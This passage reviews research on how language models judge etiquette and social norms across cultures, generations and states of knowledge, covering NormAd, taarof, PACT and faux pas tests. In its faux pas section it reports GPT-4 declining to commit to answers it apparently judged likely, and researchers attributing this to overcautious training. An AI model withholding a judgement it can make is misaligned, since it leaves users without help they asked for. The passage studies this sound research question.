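A model that misjudges behaviour in another country may not know the local norm, or may know it and fail to apply it. Rao, Yerukola and colleagues (2024), in *NORMAD*, designed a test to separate these. They had GPT-4 turn etiquette advice for 75 countries into about 2,600 short stories, each ending with a question about whether what a character did was acceptable. The advice came from the Cultural Atlas, an Australian educational website. The stories don't mention where they take place, and the model gets one of three kinds of context. For a story in which Sarah eats with her left hand, these would be:

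- the country: India
- the country and a general value: India, and hygiene in dining
- the exact rule: avoid eating with your left hand.

A model given only the country has to supply the rule itself before comparing it with the story. The difference between this score and its score when given the rule should therefore measure missing knowledge.

The scores in the original paper are now out of date. GPT-4 was right 87.6% of the time when given the rule, and the best models reached 59% to 63% when given the country and value and 51% to 56% when given only the country. People reached 95.6% with the rule and 91.6% with the country and value. The 91.6% comes from only 36 stories, about India, China and South Korea, and students from those countries judged the stories about their own country, while the models were tested on 75 countries. Rao and colleagues didn't test people with the country alone.

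Newer models show a similar drop. In *When "Neutral" Means Irrelevant*, Singh, Pathak and colleagues (2026) found that Gemini 3.8 Flash scored 92.8% when given the rule, 71.5% when given the country and value, and 65.3% when given only the country. GPT-5.6 Luna scored 89.5%, 62.6% and 55.9%. Most of the drop comes from the way the test handles one kind of story, so these figures are weak evidence that recent models know little about etiquette abroad.

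The test allows the answers yes, no and neither. "Neither" is correct for the 30% of stories in which the rule has nothing to do with what happens. In one of these, a guest greets a host and thanks her before leaving, and the rule is about dressing neatly. A model can identify the rule as irrelevant only if it is given the rule. If it is given only the country, "Peru", the sensible answer is that thanking a host is fine. Gemini 3.8 Flash got none of the "neither" stories right when given only the country.

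The results change when they are left out. Based on the figures that Singh and colleagues give for each answer, Gemini judged about 97% of the remaining stories correctly when given the rule and 94% when given only the country. GPT-5.6 Luna's accuracy fell from 97% to 80%, mainly because it accepted many violations. Both models can therefore apply a stated rule to a short story with few errors. Gemini also seems to know most of the etiquette, while GPT-5.6 Luna has real gaps in its knowledge. These gaps can be large for particular customs. One of the seven models tested accepted all 22 stories in which someone breaks a Latin American norm about gifts, while another accepted only one.

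The irrelevant rules don't fully explain the models' errors on stories whose correct answer was "neither". Given only the country and value, the students in the original study recognised about nine in ten of these stories, though there were only about a dozen of them, while Gemini recognised 15%. The students may have had a better idea of what "neither" meant. When Singh and colleagues added a clause defining it, the models' average success on these stories, given the country and value, rose from 14% to 50%, but they gave more wrong answers on the other stories.

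*The Curious Case of Curiosity across Human Cultures and LLMs* (2025) reports that GPT-5 did worse on the NormAd stories when the country was named, scoring 53.7% instead of 59.2%, and suggests that larger models may flatten cultural differences. But naming a country could also have lowered the score by making GPT-5 less likely to answer "neither", and the overall score isn't enough to tell which happened.

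Gemini's 94% on NormAd is compatible with a related model's cross-cultural correlation of 0.33 in the 90-society study. NormAd covers customs that somebody thought worth writing down for foreigners. The study's survey mostly covers behaviour that nobody explains to visitors, and it measures how acceptable people find that behaviour, not just whether they accept it. A few of the NormAd stories may also be easy to judge without knowing the country, if the violation would seem rude anywhere.

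### Several norms at once

Norms are harder to apply when several are relevant at once. *CultureForest* (2026), also based on the Cultural Atlas, contains 5,378 questions about 53 countries and regions. Each question describes a situation in which three norms apply and offers four ways to behave, only one of which respects all three. GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each chose correctly 92% of the time, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 did so 96% of the time. When the models instead had to judge each option separately as appropriate or not, they judged all four correctly only 51% to 53% of the time.

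Part of this drop is due to the scoring, because a single mistake in four judgments fails the question. If the mistakes were independent, a score of 53% would mean about 85% accuracy on each option. That is still far from reliable, and accuracy on single options is closer to what a user needs, since someone who asks whether a planned remark is all right rarely supplies three worse ones for comparison. Putting the three norms in the prompt raised the scores but didn't solve the problem, so the models were partly failing to apply the norms. GPT-5.2 knew fewer of the norms than the other leading models but made the most accurate judgments, which also points to a difference between knowing norms and applying them.

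When the models wrote their own suggestions, they hardly ever broke a norm. A small model that the researchers had trained to check the replies classified about 0.5% of GPT-5.2's as violating the strictest norms. But a third of GPT-5.2's replies neither followed the norm nor broke it. Such replies won't cause offence, but they may leave out a custom the traveller needed to know.

Liang and colleagues also found that the form of the question affects the results. When they asked about one country at a time, Llama 4 Maverick linked a third of culture-specific norms to at least one country counted as wrong. Some of those answers may have been right, since neighbouring countries share many customs and one of the wrong options always came from the same region as the correct one.

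### The taxi driver who refuses payment

Taarof is a Persian system of ritual politeness in which people make offers they expect others to refuse, turn down things they want, and play down compliments. For example, if a driver in Iran says "Be my guest this time" at the end of a ride, the passenger should insist on paying rather than thank him and get out.

For *We Politely Insist* (2025), Gohari Sadr, Heidariasl and colleagues wrote 450 scenes like this and asked five models for the next line. Taarof was expected in 70% of the scenes and out of place in the rest. If a boss gets up for coffee and offers an employee some, the employee should decline at first. But if an employee brings a traditional tea to a meeting for everyone to try, a chief executive who declines it may seem disrespectful. GPT-4 judged whether each reply met the expectation, and its judgments matched human ones on 94% of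 a sample of 50.

The researchers also gave 30 of the scenes to 33 people: 11 native Persian speakers, 11 heritage speakers, who had a family connection to the language, and 11 people with no Iranian background.

| | Taarof expected | Taarof out of place |
|---|---|---|
| Native speakers | 81.8% | 90.9% |
| Heritage speakers | 60.0% | 87.3% |
| Non-Iranians | 42.3% | 81.8% |
| Five models | 34–42% | 76–93% |

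The models did about as well as foreigners at taarof, the Persian custom of ritual politeness. The groups of people were small, and the models (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku, DeepSeek V3 and two small Llama-based models) are old, so newer ones may do better. Native speakers also missed nearly a fifth of the expected replies, which were based on books and articles about taarof that people don't always follow.

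A reply can be polite by ordinary standards and still not follow taarof. A standard classifier rated 84.5% of one Llama model's replies as polite or somewhat polite, but only 41.7% met the expectation where taarof applied. For example, telling the driver "That's very kind, thank you so much!" is polite but doesn't meet the expectation. Non-Iranian participants also made the opposite mistake, refusing when they should have accepted. In one scene, a host kept insisting that a guest take some chocolate. One participant replied, "Excuse me? I said no!", although by that point the guest was expected to accept out of respect.

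Writing the prompts in Persian helped far more than using local languages did in the 90-society study. DeepSeek V3 rose from 36.6% to 68.6%, and GPT-4o gained 33 points. Removing the words "in Iran" from the English prompts made almost no difference to the three larger models, so they had made little use of the country's name. They had evidently learned much more about taarof than their English answers reflected. Persian may have helped more because a model writing in it can reuse the phrases Persian speakers use in such scenes, whereas the 90-society study required estimating a number on a scale, where such phrases don't help.

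Examples and training also helped. Twelve sample exchanges in the prompt raised the small Llama model's score on scenes that called for taarof from 37.2% to 57.6%. Training the model to prefer good replies over bad ones raised that score to 79.5%, close to the native speakers' score. Its score on scenes where taarof was out of place also rose, from 63.0% to 70.4%, so it hadn't simply learned to refuse everything. This suggests that developers can teach a model a ritual with fairly little effort once someone has written the examples. However, each scene tested only a single reply, and real taarof goes back and forth several times.

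The models gave some correct replies for the wrong reasons. GPT-4o met the expectations of taarof in 43.6% of scenes when the other person was a woman and 30.9% when it was a man, and the models often justified their replies by saying, for example, that men should pay. Some non-Iranian participants reasoned in the same way. In these scenes taarof calls for the same reply to a man as to a woman, so a model that insists on paying because its companion is a woman may let a male friend pay without protest.

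## Differences between generations

A 65-year-old president and a 25-year-old employee may disagree about "Morning, Barkley" because they grew up with different rules for first names. A model judging the greeting can make three kinds of mistakes about age. It may misjudge how older and younger people would rate the greeting. It may give the wrong weight to the ages of the speaker and listener, since the same words can sound ruder from someone younger than from someone the president's own age. Or it may not know how norms have changed.

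Researchers have tested on a large scale how the ages of the people involved affect judgments, and have compared models' estimates of change with two surveys taken twenty years apart. The evidence on judges of different ages mainly covers values, such as religious belief, with much less on manners.

### When a norm conflicts with a preference

GPT-4o-mini included differences between generations in the rubric it wrote for itself, but that doesn't show that age affects its verdicts. PACT, a test built by Borah and colleagues, changes only the ages in a scene. Each scene has an actor, who can follow the local norm or do what he prefers, and a receiver, who is from the country where the scene takes place. At a dinner in India, for example, guests usually wait for the host to begin, but the actor would like to start while the food is hot. The model has to choose between following the norm and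 allowing the preference.

The scenes come from the NormAd etiquette stories and from CultureAtlas, a collection based on Wikipedia. GPT-4o wrote the preferences, and human annotators found 96% of a sample plausible. Borah and colleagues then made 48 versions of each scene, for a total of 318,720. The actor comes from the receiver's country, a nearby country or a distant one, and each of the two people is younger or older, and male or female. The researchers also varied whether the actor, the receiver or both favoured the personal option. The test measures how much freedom a model gives people to depart from a norm, and neither choice counts as correct.

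### Country and age

Country shifted the models' choices by 7.8%, age by 1% and gender by 0.7%. These figures aren't quite comparable, because each norm belongs to one country, such as covering one's hair before going out in Afghanistan or tipping in an American restaurant. A model that treats the Afghan norm as more binding may be responding to the custom rather than the country's name. Borah and colleagues acknowledge that the country results partly reflect which norms the test contains for each country.

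The actor's country allows a fairer comparison with age because it varies within the same scene. The models allowed the preference in 12.2% of cases when the actor was local and in up to 16.7% when the actor came from nearby or far away. This difference of 4.5 points is about three times the 1.4-point difference between younger actors (15.4%) and older ones (14.0%). The receiver's age made a difference of half a point.

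The effect of age also depended on the model. The table shows how often four of the six models allowed the preference. The other two, Mistral and OLMo, allowed it less than 4% of the time whatever the ages, so any effect of age would be hard to detect.

| Actor and receiver | Llama | GPT-5.4-mini | DeepSeek | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Younger actor, younger receiver | 37.9% | 32.1% | 24.5% | 13.2% |
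| Younger actor, older receiver | 34.8% | 32.0% | 24.1% | 13.3% |
| Older actor, younger receiver | 32.8% | 30.8% | 24.0% | 11.5% |
| Older actor, older receiver | 31.2% | 31.7% | 23.4% | 12.3% |

Age made a noticeable difference only in Llama, where it was worth up to 6.7 points. In GPT-5.4-mini the largest gap was 1.3 points.

None of the six models gave the least freedom to younger people dealing with older ones, as would be expected if they treated age mainly as seniority. Llama gave younger actors about three points less freedom with an older receiver than with a younger one, but it was strictest when both people were old. The models seem to apply customs more strictly to older people, whoever they are dealing with. The age gap matters to an employee wondering how to greet the president, but these models gave it little weight. In the study by Weng and colleagues, GPT-4o likewise flagged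 fewer violations when a younger person wrote to an older one than when both were middle-aged.

### Reasons that change with age

When a person in a scene was made older, the reason a model gave often changed from freedom to deference. In one scene in Iran, the actor would rather offer something with his left hand, although custom calls for the right hand or both. When the actor was an older man, the model chose the custom and explained that older men there are expected to observe it. When he was younger, it allowed the left hand because both people preferred it and it was more comfortable. In another scene, the question was whether to greet the elders first. When the receiver was older, the model called this a deeply ingrained tradition. When the receiver was younger, it said that talking to people of one's own age first was not impolite.

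In these examples, the verdict and the reason changed together. An opposite verdict needs a different justification, so the examples don't show that reasoning about deference caused the change. Borah and colleagues suggest that the training text associates youth with independence and old age with tradition.

A similar association appears when models write for readers of different ages. In *Who Gets Which Message?* (Islam, 2026), GPT-4o, Llama 3.3 and Mistral Large wrote messages about climate and energy for particular groups. Messages for young people tended to be more assertive and progressive, while those for people over 65 more often expressed warmth, care and traditional themes. The study did not test how models judge what others say.

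### Training matters more than age

The choice of model affected judgments far more than anyone's age did. In one set of runs, the least permissive model allowed 0.8% of preferences and the most permissive allowed 34.2%. Part of this difference comes from instruction tuning, the training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. Borah and colleagues compared models before and after this training and found that Llama allowed many more preferences afterwards and Qwen slightly more, while DeepSeek and especially Mistral moved towards following the norm.

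The developers' descriptions of their training suggest a possible explanation. Meta says it trained Llama on human preferences for helpfulness and safety, which might teach a model to give weight to a stated wish. Mistral mentions only fine-tuning on instructions. But these descriptions omit most details of the training, and Borah and colleagues don't treat them as proof.

Five of the six models were also very small, with between 4 and 8 billion parameters, and the sixth, GPT-5.4-mini, is a reduced version of a larger model. Borah and colleagues ran larger versions of the five open models, with up to 70 billion parameters, but only to compare how often they allowed preferences overall. Llama's rate fell from 33.7% to 29.0%, and Qwen's rose from 13.1% to 16.7%. Since they didn't repeat the age analysis on these versions, the results are weak evidence of how today's leading models treat age.

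### How people answered in five countries

Borah and colleagues also gave 63 of the scenes to 200 people in Brazil, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States. Participants said what they would do in the actor's place and what most people would consider appropriate. The table shows how often they chose the personal preference.

| Participants' country | What I would do | What most people would find appropriate |
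|---|---|---|
| Brazil | 42.1% | 30.0% |
| India | 23.9% | 18.6% |
| United Kingdom | 23.9% | 21.8% |
| United States | 22.9% | 26.8% |
| South Africa | 33.9% | 41.1% |

Brazilians allowed themselves more freedom than they thought others would approve of, but Americans and South Africans allowed themselves less. Without a persona, the models chose the preference in 32.6% of answers about themselves and 15.3% of answers about what is appropriate, a wider gap than people showed in any of the five countries.

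The country where the scene took place predicted people's answers best, and the receiver's age and gender had no detectable effect. This suggests that the models' weak response to the receiver's age may be about right. The study can't show whether people would give a younger actor more freedom, because each participant played the actor.

GPT-5.4-mini matched the majority's answer most often, but no model was good at predicting which scenes divided people. Borah and colleagues had each model answer as people of various countries, ages and genders, then tested whether its answers varied more on the scenes where people disagreed more. GPT-5.4-mini had the highest correlation, 0.24, which means that the variation in its answers accounts for about 6% of the variation in human disagreement. Even a perfect model would have scored below 1, since each scene had only about 33 human answers per question.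 But the models' answers also varied very little. On average, 96.4% of a model's answers about what is appropriate in a scene, across all the people it played, matched its most common answer to that scene.

Another of the paper's measures makes some models look closer to people than they were. Llama's error on the personal question without a persona is only 0.03, which matches the gap between its overall rate of allowing preferences (24.4%) and a human rate of about 27%. The other models' errors also match the gaps between their overall rates and the human rate. A model could therefore score well on this measure while choosing the preference in the wrong scenes.

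### Older and younger judges

The most direct comparison of models with people of different ages concerns values. In *The Generation Gap*, Liu, Maturi and colleagues (2024) gave six models, including GPT-3.5 and several small open models, questions from the World Values Survey, which covers religion, politics, security and other subjects. They compared the models' answers with those of survey respondents in six age groups in each of 62 countries. In the United States, the models' answers were generally closer to those of younger people. The tendency was similar in China but weaker in Ethiopia and Nigeria, and there were exceptions, such as questions about happiness.

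The size of this bias is hard to judge because Liu and colleagues ranked the age groups by their distance from the model and measured how steadily the rank rose with age. A model almost equally far from all six groups can therefore get the same score as one that is close to 20-year-olds and far from pensioners. On some questions, the model's answer was far from every age group's answer.

Telling a model to answer as someone of a given country and age didn't reliably bring its answers closer to those of real people. Liu and colleagues added a sentence such as "Suppose you are from [country] and your age is between" two ages, and compared ChatGPT's answers with those of Americans in that age range. The answers came no closer in 8 of the 13 categories. The added sentence did help with a question about radio news, where ChatGPT correctly reported that older people listen more. Liu and colleagues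 tested models that are now old and tried only simple prompts.

Values are also only an indirect guide to manners. A language model could share a 25-year-old's views on religion and still judge a first-name greeting as a 65-year-old would. Borah and colleagues tested manners more directly, asking participants to judge etiquette and having language models play people of different ages. Participants' age and gender didn't significantly predict their answers, and neither did the ages and genders the language models played. But removing these details from the statistical model changed its fit by exactly 0.00, which is suspicious because removing a real variable almost always changes the fit at least slightly. Other terms left in the statistical model may have absorbed the effect of age.

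Another partial test comes from the separate estimates for university students that Eriksson and colleagues collected from GPT-5. For the average scenario, these correlated at 0.73 across societies with GPT-5's estimates for people in general. The researchers take this as a sign that naming students changed the answers. But two sets of GPT-5's answers to the same question would be expected to correlate at only about 0.77, so most of the difference between the student and general estimates could be noise.

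None of these three studies compares a model's estimates of how younger and older people would rate the same remark with those groups' actual ratings. The 90-society survey recorded participants' ages but included relatively few older people.

### What changed in twenty years

Twelve of the behaviours in that survey, and all ten situations, came from an earlier survey that ran from 2000 to 2003. *Everyday norms have become more permissive over time and vary across cultures* compares the two. The overall shift was only about 0.03 points on a scale from −2.5 to 2.5, but ratings of some behaviours moved in the same direction in almost every society. The table shows nine of the twelve behaviours, averaged over 22 societies.

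| Behaviour | Change in rating | Societies where it became more acceptable |
|---|---|---|
| Cry | +0.56 | 100% |
| Listen to music on headphones | +0.48 | 95.5% |
| Eat | +0.28 | 86.4% |
| Read the newspaper | +0.20 | 90.9% |
| Curse or swear | +0.09 | 59.1% |
| Talk | −0.02 | 45.5% |
| Laugh out loud | −0.19 | 40.9% |
| Argue | −0.31 | 13.6% |
| Flirt | −0.34 | 18.2% |

Arguing and flirting became less acceptable in most societies, and the rating for talking hardly changed, so the study's title doesn't describe conversation well. Vulgar behaviour became less acceptable overall, though the researchers had expected it to become more acceptable as people cared less about purity. They suggest that people may have become more concerned about offending others. Swearing doesn't fit this explanation well, since it became slightly more acceptable.

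The comparison covers only two points in time, with different respondents at each, so it can't show whether norms changed gradually or whether individuals changed their minds. It adjusts for age, but it doesn't compare the generations alive today.

### Models' estimates of the change

Eriksson and colleagues tested whether models could estimate these changes. For the 26 societies and 120 scenarios common to both surveys, they asked each model to estimate the average rating now and the rating people would have given "twenty years ago, say, in year 2003". The difference between the two is the model's estimate of the change. The table shows how often the estimates had the right direction and how closely they followed the measured changes across scenarios, with and without the ten scenarios about headphones.

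| | Direction right, all scenarios | Direction right, no headphones | Correlation, all scenarios | Correlation, no headphones |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 52% | 50% | 0.243 | −0.082 |
| GPT-5.4 | 46% | 45% | −0.002 | −0.089 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 50% | 46% | 0.227 | 0.005 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 65% | 62% | 0.462 | 0.345 |
| Always guessing "more permissive" | 56% | 51% | – | – |

Three of the four models did worse than a rule that always guesses "more permissive". Gemini did better, but its 95% confidence interval runs from 56% to 74%, so its lead over the rule is uncertain.

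GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.6 had modest positive correlations when the headphones scenarios were included and none when they were removed. The correlations apparently reflected little besides the spread of headphones, a much-discussed change brought about by portable music players and then smartphones. The two models' estimates can hardly have captured the change in attitudes to crying, which was even larger and occurred in every society. Gemini's estimates did reflect some changes in other norms, but greatly understated them. Without the headphones scenarios, its estimates rose by only 0.08 points for each point of measured change.

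The direction score is somewhat harsh because it gives equal weight to every scenario whose average rating moved by more than 0.01 points, even though some of the small shifts may be due to chance. The correlations give more weight to large changes, but they are just as poor for three of the models.

The models also gave different estimates of what had changed, with correlations of only 0.19 to 0.49 between pairs of the three newer models. The models had tended to make the same mistakes about American norms, but they don't seem to make the same mistakes about what had changed.

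Old training text can explain little of why all four models rated behaviour as less acceptable than people did in the 90-society study. The models' estimates were too low by many times the small overall shift in people's ratings in the twenty years after 2003. A model that reproduced the norms of 2003 exactly would have been much less strict than these four.

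## Whether the people involved knew the norm

To judge the greeting "Morning, Barkley" as people do, a model has to take into account whether the employee knew that the president insists on being called "Dr." GPT-4o-mini's rubric included awareness of the norm, but nobody measured how that awareness affected the verdicts.

The closest evidence comes from the faux pas test, in which a speaker hurts or embarrasses someone because he doesn't know, or has forgotten, a relevant fact. In 2023 GPT-4 did worse on it than people, mainly because it didn't give a definite answer. Newer models do well on similar tests. But these tests mostly check whether a model can tell if the speaker knew the fact, so they show little about how much a model excuses a speaker who didn't.

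### Four kinds of awareness

Suppose that everyone at the firm addresses the president as "Dr. Barkley", and an employee says "Morning, Barkley". The words can stay the same while what the two people know changes:

- The employee may not know the norm, because he started today and his last firm used first names.
- He may know the norm but not the relevant facts, because he takes Barkley for another new employee.
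- Barkley may not notice the breach, because he is reading a message and catches only "Morning".
- Both may notice, and each may know that the other has, because the employee winces and Barkley sees him do it.

People usually blame someone less for acting in ignorance. In a 2007 study by Liane Young and colleagues, people read stories such as one about a woman who puts white powder in a friend's coffee. They judged her more harshly when she mistook sugar for poison and the friend was unharmed than when she mistook poison for sugar and the friend died. That study concerns ignorance of facts rather than norms. Ignorance of a norm probably excuses less when the speaker could easily have asked, so an employee in his tenth year would get less leniency than one on his first morning.

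If Barkley doesn't notice, the greeting offends nobody, but a bystander would probably still think badly of an employee who meant it as an insult. Mutual awareness matters more for what happens next, because once each man knows that the other noticed, the employee can hardly pretend he didn't, and his silence may look deliberate. An employee who never notices has no reason to feel the guilt or shame that Rai and colleagues asked people and models to predict.

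To follow the version with the wince, a model needs to represent beliefs about beliefs. Judging manners rarely takes more than two or three such layers, and the evidence on how well models handle them is mixed. *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (2026) tested models on stories about moved objects. OpenAI's o3 was right 91% of the time about what one character believed, 73% about what one character thought another believed, and 47% at four layers. DeepSeek-V3 fell only from 65% at one layer to 61% at four. On a different set of stories, *LLMs achieve adult human performance on higher-order theory of mind tasks* found that GPT-4 matched adults overall and beat them at six layers.

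### The faux pas test, question by question

Psychologists devised the faux pas test in the 1990s for adults with brain lesions and later adapted it for autistic children. Holl-Etten, Schnaderbeck and colleagues (2026), in *Applied Theory of Mind and Large Language Models*, used a version with ten faux pas stories and ten control stories. In one story, Helen's husband is planning a surprise party for her and asks her friend Sarah to keep it secret. When Helen visits, Sarah spills coffee on a new dress and says she was going to wear it to Helen's party. Helen asks, "What party?" Eight questions follow the story.

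| Question | What it tests | A good answer |
|---|---|---|
| Did anyone say something awkward, or something they shouldn't have said? | Detecting the faux pas | Yes |
| Who said it? | Identifying the speaker | Sarah |
| Why was it awkward? | Understanding why the remark was inappropriate | It gave away the surprise |
| Why did she say it? | Inferring her intention | She was upset about the dress and forgot |
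| Did Sarah remember that the party was a surprise? | Inferring what she had in mind | No |
| How did Helen feel? | Empathy | Confused, or disappointed |
| What got spilled on the dress? | Remembering the story | Coffee |
| Who was the party for? | Remembering the story | Helen |

The fifth question distinguishes a faux pas from a deliberate insult or betrayal. It doesn't distinguish forgetting from never having known, although people might blame Sarah, who forgot a warning from Helen's husband, more than a guest who never heard the party was secret.

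The scoring of the first question counts some moral judgments as failures to understand the story, which affects comparisons with people. In this version, a respondent who doesn't answer yes gets no points for that story. But some people think a speaker who didn't know did nothing wrong. According to the supplement to *Testing theory of mind in large language models and humans* (2024), a sizeable minority answered no for this reason, even though they could usually point out the hurtful remark and knew that the speaker was unaware.

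The same supplement describes a story in which Alice has won a competition that Emma badly wanted to win. Alice tells her, "I'm sorry about your story." Emma asks what she means, and Alice replies, "Oh nothing." When Alice first spoke, she didn't realise that Emma hadn't heard the result, but by the end she did. The researchers accepted either answer to the question of whether Alice realised this. Blame would depend on what Alice knew when she first spoke, and what she ought to do next would depend on what she knew by the end.

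### GPT-4's reluctance to commit

*Testing theory of mind in large language models and humans* (Strachan, Albergo and colleagues, 2024) used a shorter version with four questions. In one story, Jill has just put up new curtains when her friend Lisa calls them horrible and says she hopes Jill will get new ones. The first two questions ask whether anyone said something they shouldn't have and what it was, and the third asks about a detail of the story. The fourth asks whether Lisa knew the curtains were new. The correct answer is no, and the main score depends only on this question.

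The researchers ran each model 15 times in 2023 and compared the answers with those of 51 people. Holl-Etten and colleagues give rounded scores of 90% for people and 60% for GPT-4. GPT-4 matched or beat people on the other tests in the study, which covered irony, hints, false beliefs and stories about lies and misunderstandings.

GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 understood that Jill would feel hurt. When asked whether Lisa knew, they usually answered that the story didn't make this clear, and only 2 of 349 responses said that the speaker knew. Strachan and colleagues considered three explanations. GPT-4 might be unable to infer what Lisa knew, it might recognize that she may not have known but be unable to judge which possibility was more likely, or it might conclude that she most likely didn't know but be too cautious to commit to that answer.

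They then asked whether it was more likely that Lisa knew or didn't know. GPT-4 answered correctly every time, which supports the third explanation. The researchers suggest that OpenAI's efforts to stop its models from making unsupported claims made them overcautious.

GPT-4 was technically right that the story doesn't establish whether the friend knew the curtains were new, since even a best friend could have known and been nasty about them anyway. But people often have to act on a guess about what someone knew, and a user who asks whether a friend meant to be hurtful gets more help from "probably not" than from "it's unclear".

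### LLaMA2's misleading high score

LLaMA2-70B, an open model from Meta, was the weakest of the three on the other tests but beat people on this one, with a perfect score in all but one run. Since every story contained a faux pas, a model could get this score by always answering that the speaker didn't know. GPT-4 could have passed the reworded test in the same way.

To check this, Strachan and colleagues wrote six new stories, each in three versions, and gave them to the models and a new group of 900 people. Depending on the version, the remark suggested that the speaker didn't know, suggested that the speaker did, or gave no clue. In the curtains story, for instance, Lisa could show that she knew by asking where Jill had found her new curtains.

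People and both GPT models changed their answers depending on the clues. LLaMA2-70B answered "didn't know" more often when the remark suggested ignorance, but it didn't distinguish between a remark that implied knowledge and one that gave no clue. Its high score therefore came at least partly from a tendency to answer "didn't know". If a user asked such a model about a colleague's repeated insults, it might answer each time that the colleague meant no harm.

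The table shows how often each group said that someone had said something they shouldn't have.

| What the remark suggested | People | GPT-4 | GPT-3.5 | LLaMA2-70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The speaker didn't know (faux pas) | 84% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| No clue | 19% | 15% | 71% | 100% |
| The speaker knew | 30% | 28% | 88% | 100% |

GPT-4 came close to people except on the real faux pas. About a sixth of people said that nobody in those stories had said anything they shouldn't have, an answer no model ever gave. Some of these people may have been excusing the speaker, as others did in the main study. If so, people sometimes decided that a speaker who didn't know hadn't violated the norm, and the models didn't. We can't tell from the table, because the researchers changed the remark itself from version to version. For example, the rate for a speaker who knew is low because most of those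 remarks were harmless.

GPT-4 remained cautious when asked about likelihood. When the remark gave no clue about whether the people involved knew the norm, GPT-4 answered that it couldn't tell in 42 of 90 cases, compared with 28 of 303 for people. When the remark implied that they did know it, GPT-4 was still unsure in 17 of 90 answers, while people never were.

### Faux pas results since 2024

Holl-Etten and colleagues tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in November 2023 and published the results in January 2026. GPT-4 came close to human accuracy on the faux pas test. The researchers had worded their prompts to prevent rambling answers that listed several possibilities, and they scored six questions about each story, so reluctance on one question had less effect on the score. GPT-4 still used words such as "maybe" in up to 42% of its answers across the study's tests.

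GPT-4o, from 2024, wasn't clearly better. In *UniToMBench* (2025), it answered 64.8% of faux pas items correctly, while the smaller GPT-4o-mini answered 73.8% correctly. Prompting the models to take a character's perspective raised GPT-4o's score to 70.7% but lowered GPT-4o-mini's to 65%. With this method, the model usually first reduces the story to what one character knows. That may work poorly for a faux pas, because a model that keeps only what Lisa knows loses the fact that makes her remark hurtful.

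*To Think or Not To Think* scores non-literal communication as a whole, including faux pas. GPT-4o scored 78% and o3 80%, so o3's extra reasoning before answering added little. In *CogToM*, Tong, Yue and colleagues (2026) tested 22 models, from Llama 2 to GPT-5.1, on 46 kinds of task that included 127 faux pas questions. Most scores on non-literal tasks were between 80% and 95%. By comparison, two trained annotators gave the same answer to 93% of the faux pas questions.

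These recent scores don't show that the 2023 problem has gone. In both studies the models chose from a list of options, which made it hard to answer that the story was unclear. The options can also reveal the answer, and *To Think or Not To Think* found that models tend to work backwards from them, so the scores may overstate the models' ability. GPT-5.1 had another advantage in *CogToM* because it wrote most of the questions and draft answers, which people then checked.

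Other tests show how well newer models keep track of who knows what:

- De Haan, van der Putten and van Duijn (2026), in *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks*, found that models trained to reason before answering cope better with changes to a story's wording. Their tests cover sarcasm and misunderstandings but not faux pas.
- The LessWrong post *frontier models still lag behind humans at robust belief* uses a strict score that counts a scenario only if every answer about it is right. People scored 87.5. GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V4 Pro all scored above 60, whereas the best model in 2023, GPT-4, scored 12.3.
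- GPT-5.1 scored only 62% on a *CogToM* task about whether someone who has or hasn't seen a thing knows about it, which young children typically master. The prompt told models to answer without reasoning, so this may understate what GPT-5.1 can do.

A model can also differ from people by tracking what someone knows more accurately than they do. Adults who know where an object really is tend to overestimate the chance that an uninformed character will look there. In a study in the *Proceedings of the 2nd Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), GPT-5 showed no such bias and gave a probability of about 100% to the place where the character believed the object was. A person who has just read that Jill's curtains are new may likewise feel that Lisa should have known. If GPT-5 doesn't share this bias in stories about remarks, it could judge Lisa more leniently than people do, and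 arguably more fairly.

### How much weight models give to norms and knowledge

A model can correctly identify that a speaker was unaware of a norm and still give this too much or too little weight. Nie, Zhang and colleagues (2023) measured such weights in *MoCa*, using 206 stories from 24 psychology papers. In 144 stories the question was what caused an outcome, and in 62 it was whether an act was morally permissible. They asked 25 people a yes-or-no question about each story. For each factor, they took the share of yes answers in stories with it and subtracted the share in stories without it. They did the same for models.

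In one story, a merry-go-round horse can hold only one child. Suzy is on it, and Billy climbs on although he isn't allowed to. The horse breaks under their combined weight, and people tend to say that Billy caused it. People are generally more likely to call someone the cause for breaking a rule about what is allowed (an injunctive norm) than for departing from what usually happens (a descriptive norm). GPT-4 and the first Claude model shared this tendency, but ChatGPT had a strong tendency in the opposite direction.

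Intention was a factor only in the moral stories, where people were more accepting of harm as a side effect than of harm as a means to an end. No model clearly showed this preference. The six factors in the causal stories included whether the person was aware of what they were doing, but Nie and colleagues focus their discussion on norms and on how unusual an event was.

GPT-4 chose the same verdict as people (yes, no or ambiguous) on 43% of the causal stories and 42% of the moral ones, only modestly better than the third expected from guessing. Misreading the stories wasn't the main reason for the disagreements, since GPT-4's explanations never misstated the facts in a sample of 20 of them. An older OpenAI model could label the factors in the causal stories with 85.5% accuracy after seeing examples. The weights are rough because the stories with a given factor also differ from the rest in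 other ways. All of these models are also old now.

More recent evidence on intended and accidental violations is indirect. Tong and colleagues found that models did much worse on a task about harmful intentions than on other tasks about intention. *The Judgment-Consequence Gap* (2026) compared models with people on cases about unhealthy behaviour. Both rated patients as less responsible if they had stopped the behaviour after their diagnosis, and the models' ratings were close to people's. But the models were much less likely to say that a patient was at fault. If the same is true of manners, a model might rate the employee as responsible for his greeting without blaming him, so the result of a test could depend on whether the researcher asks about responsibility or blame.

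### A guest who doesn't know the custom

A foreign guest often knows all the facts of a situation but not the local custom. Strachan and colleagues varied only which facts the speakers knew. Weng and colleagues varied the speakers' nationalities in their cross-cultural exchanges, but not whether the speakers knew each other's customs. Nationality is a poor measure of this knowledge, since a tourist may have read about a local custom and a child of emigrants may never have learned the customs of their parents' country.

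The Iranian taxi driver who politely refuses payment would make a good test case. In every version, the passenger thanks him and gets out without paying. In the first four, the passenger is a Canadian with or without Iranian parents, and a friend either explained taarof to him that morning or didn't mention it. Comparing these would separate the effect of knowledge from that of background. In a fifth version, the passenger knows the custom but wrongly believes that his friend has already paid, which would show whether people and models excuse ignorance of a norm as much as ignorance of a fact. A sixth would omit whether he knows the custom, to show what people and models assume.

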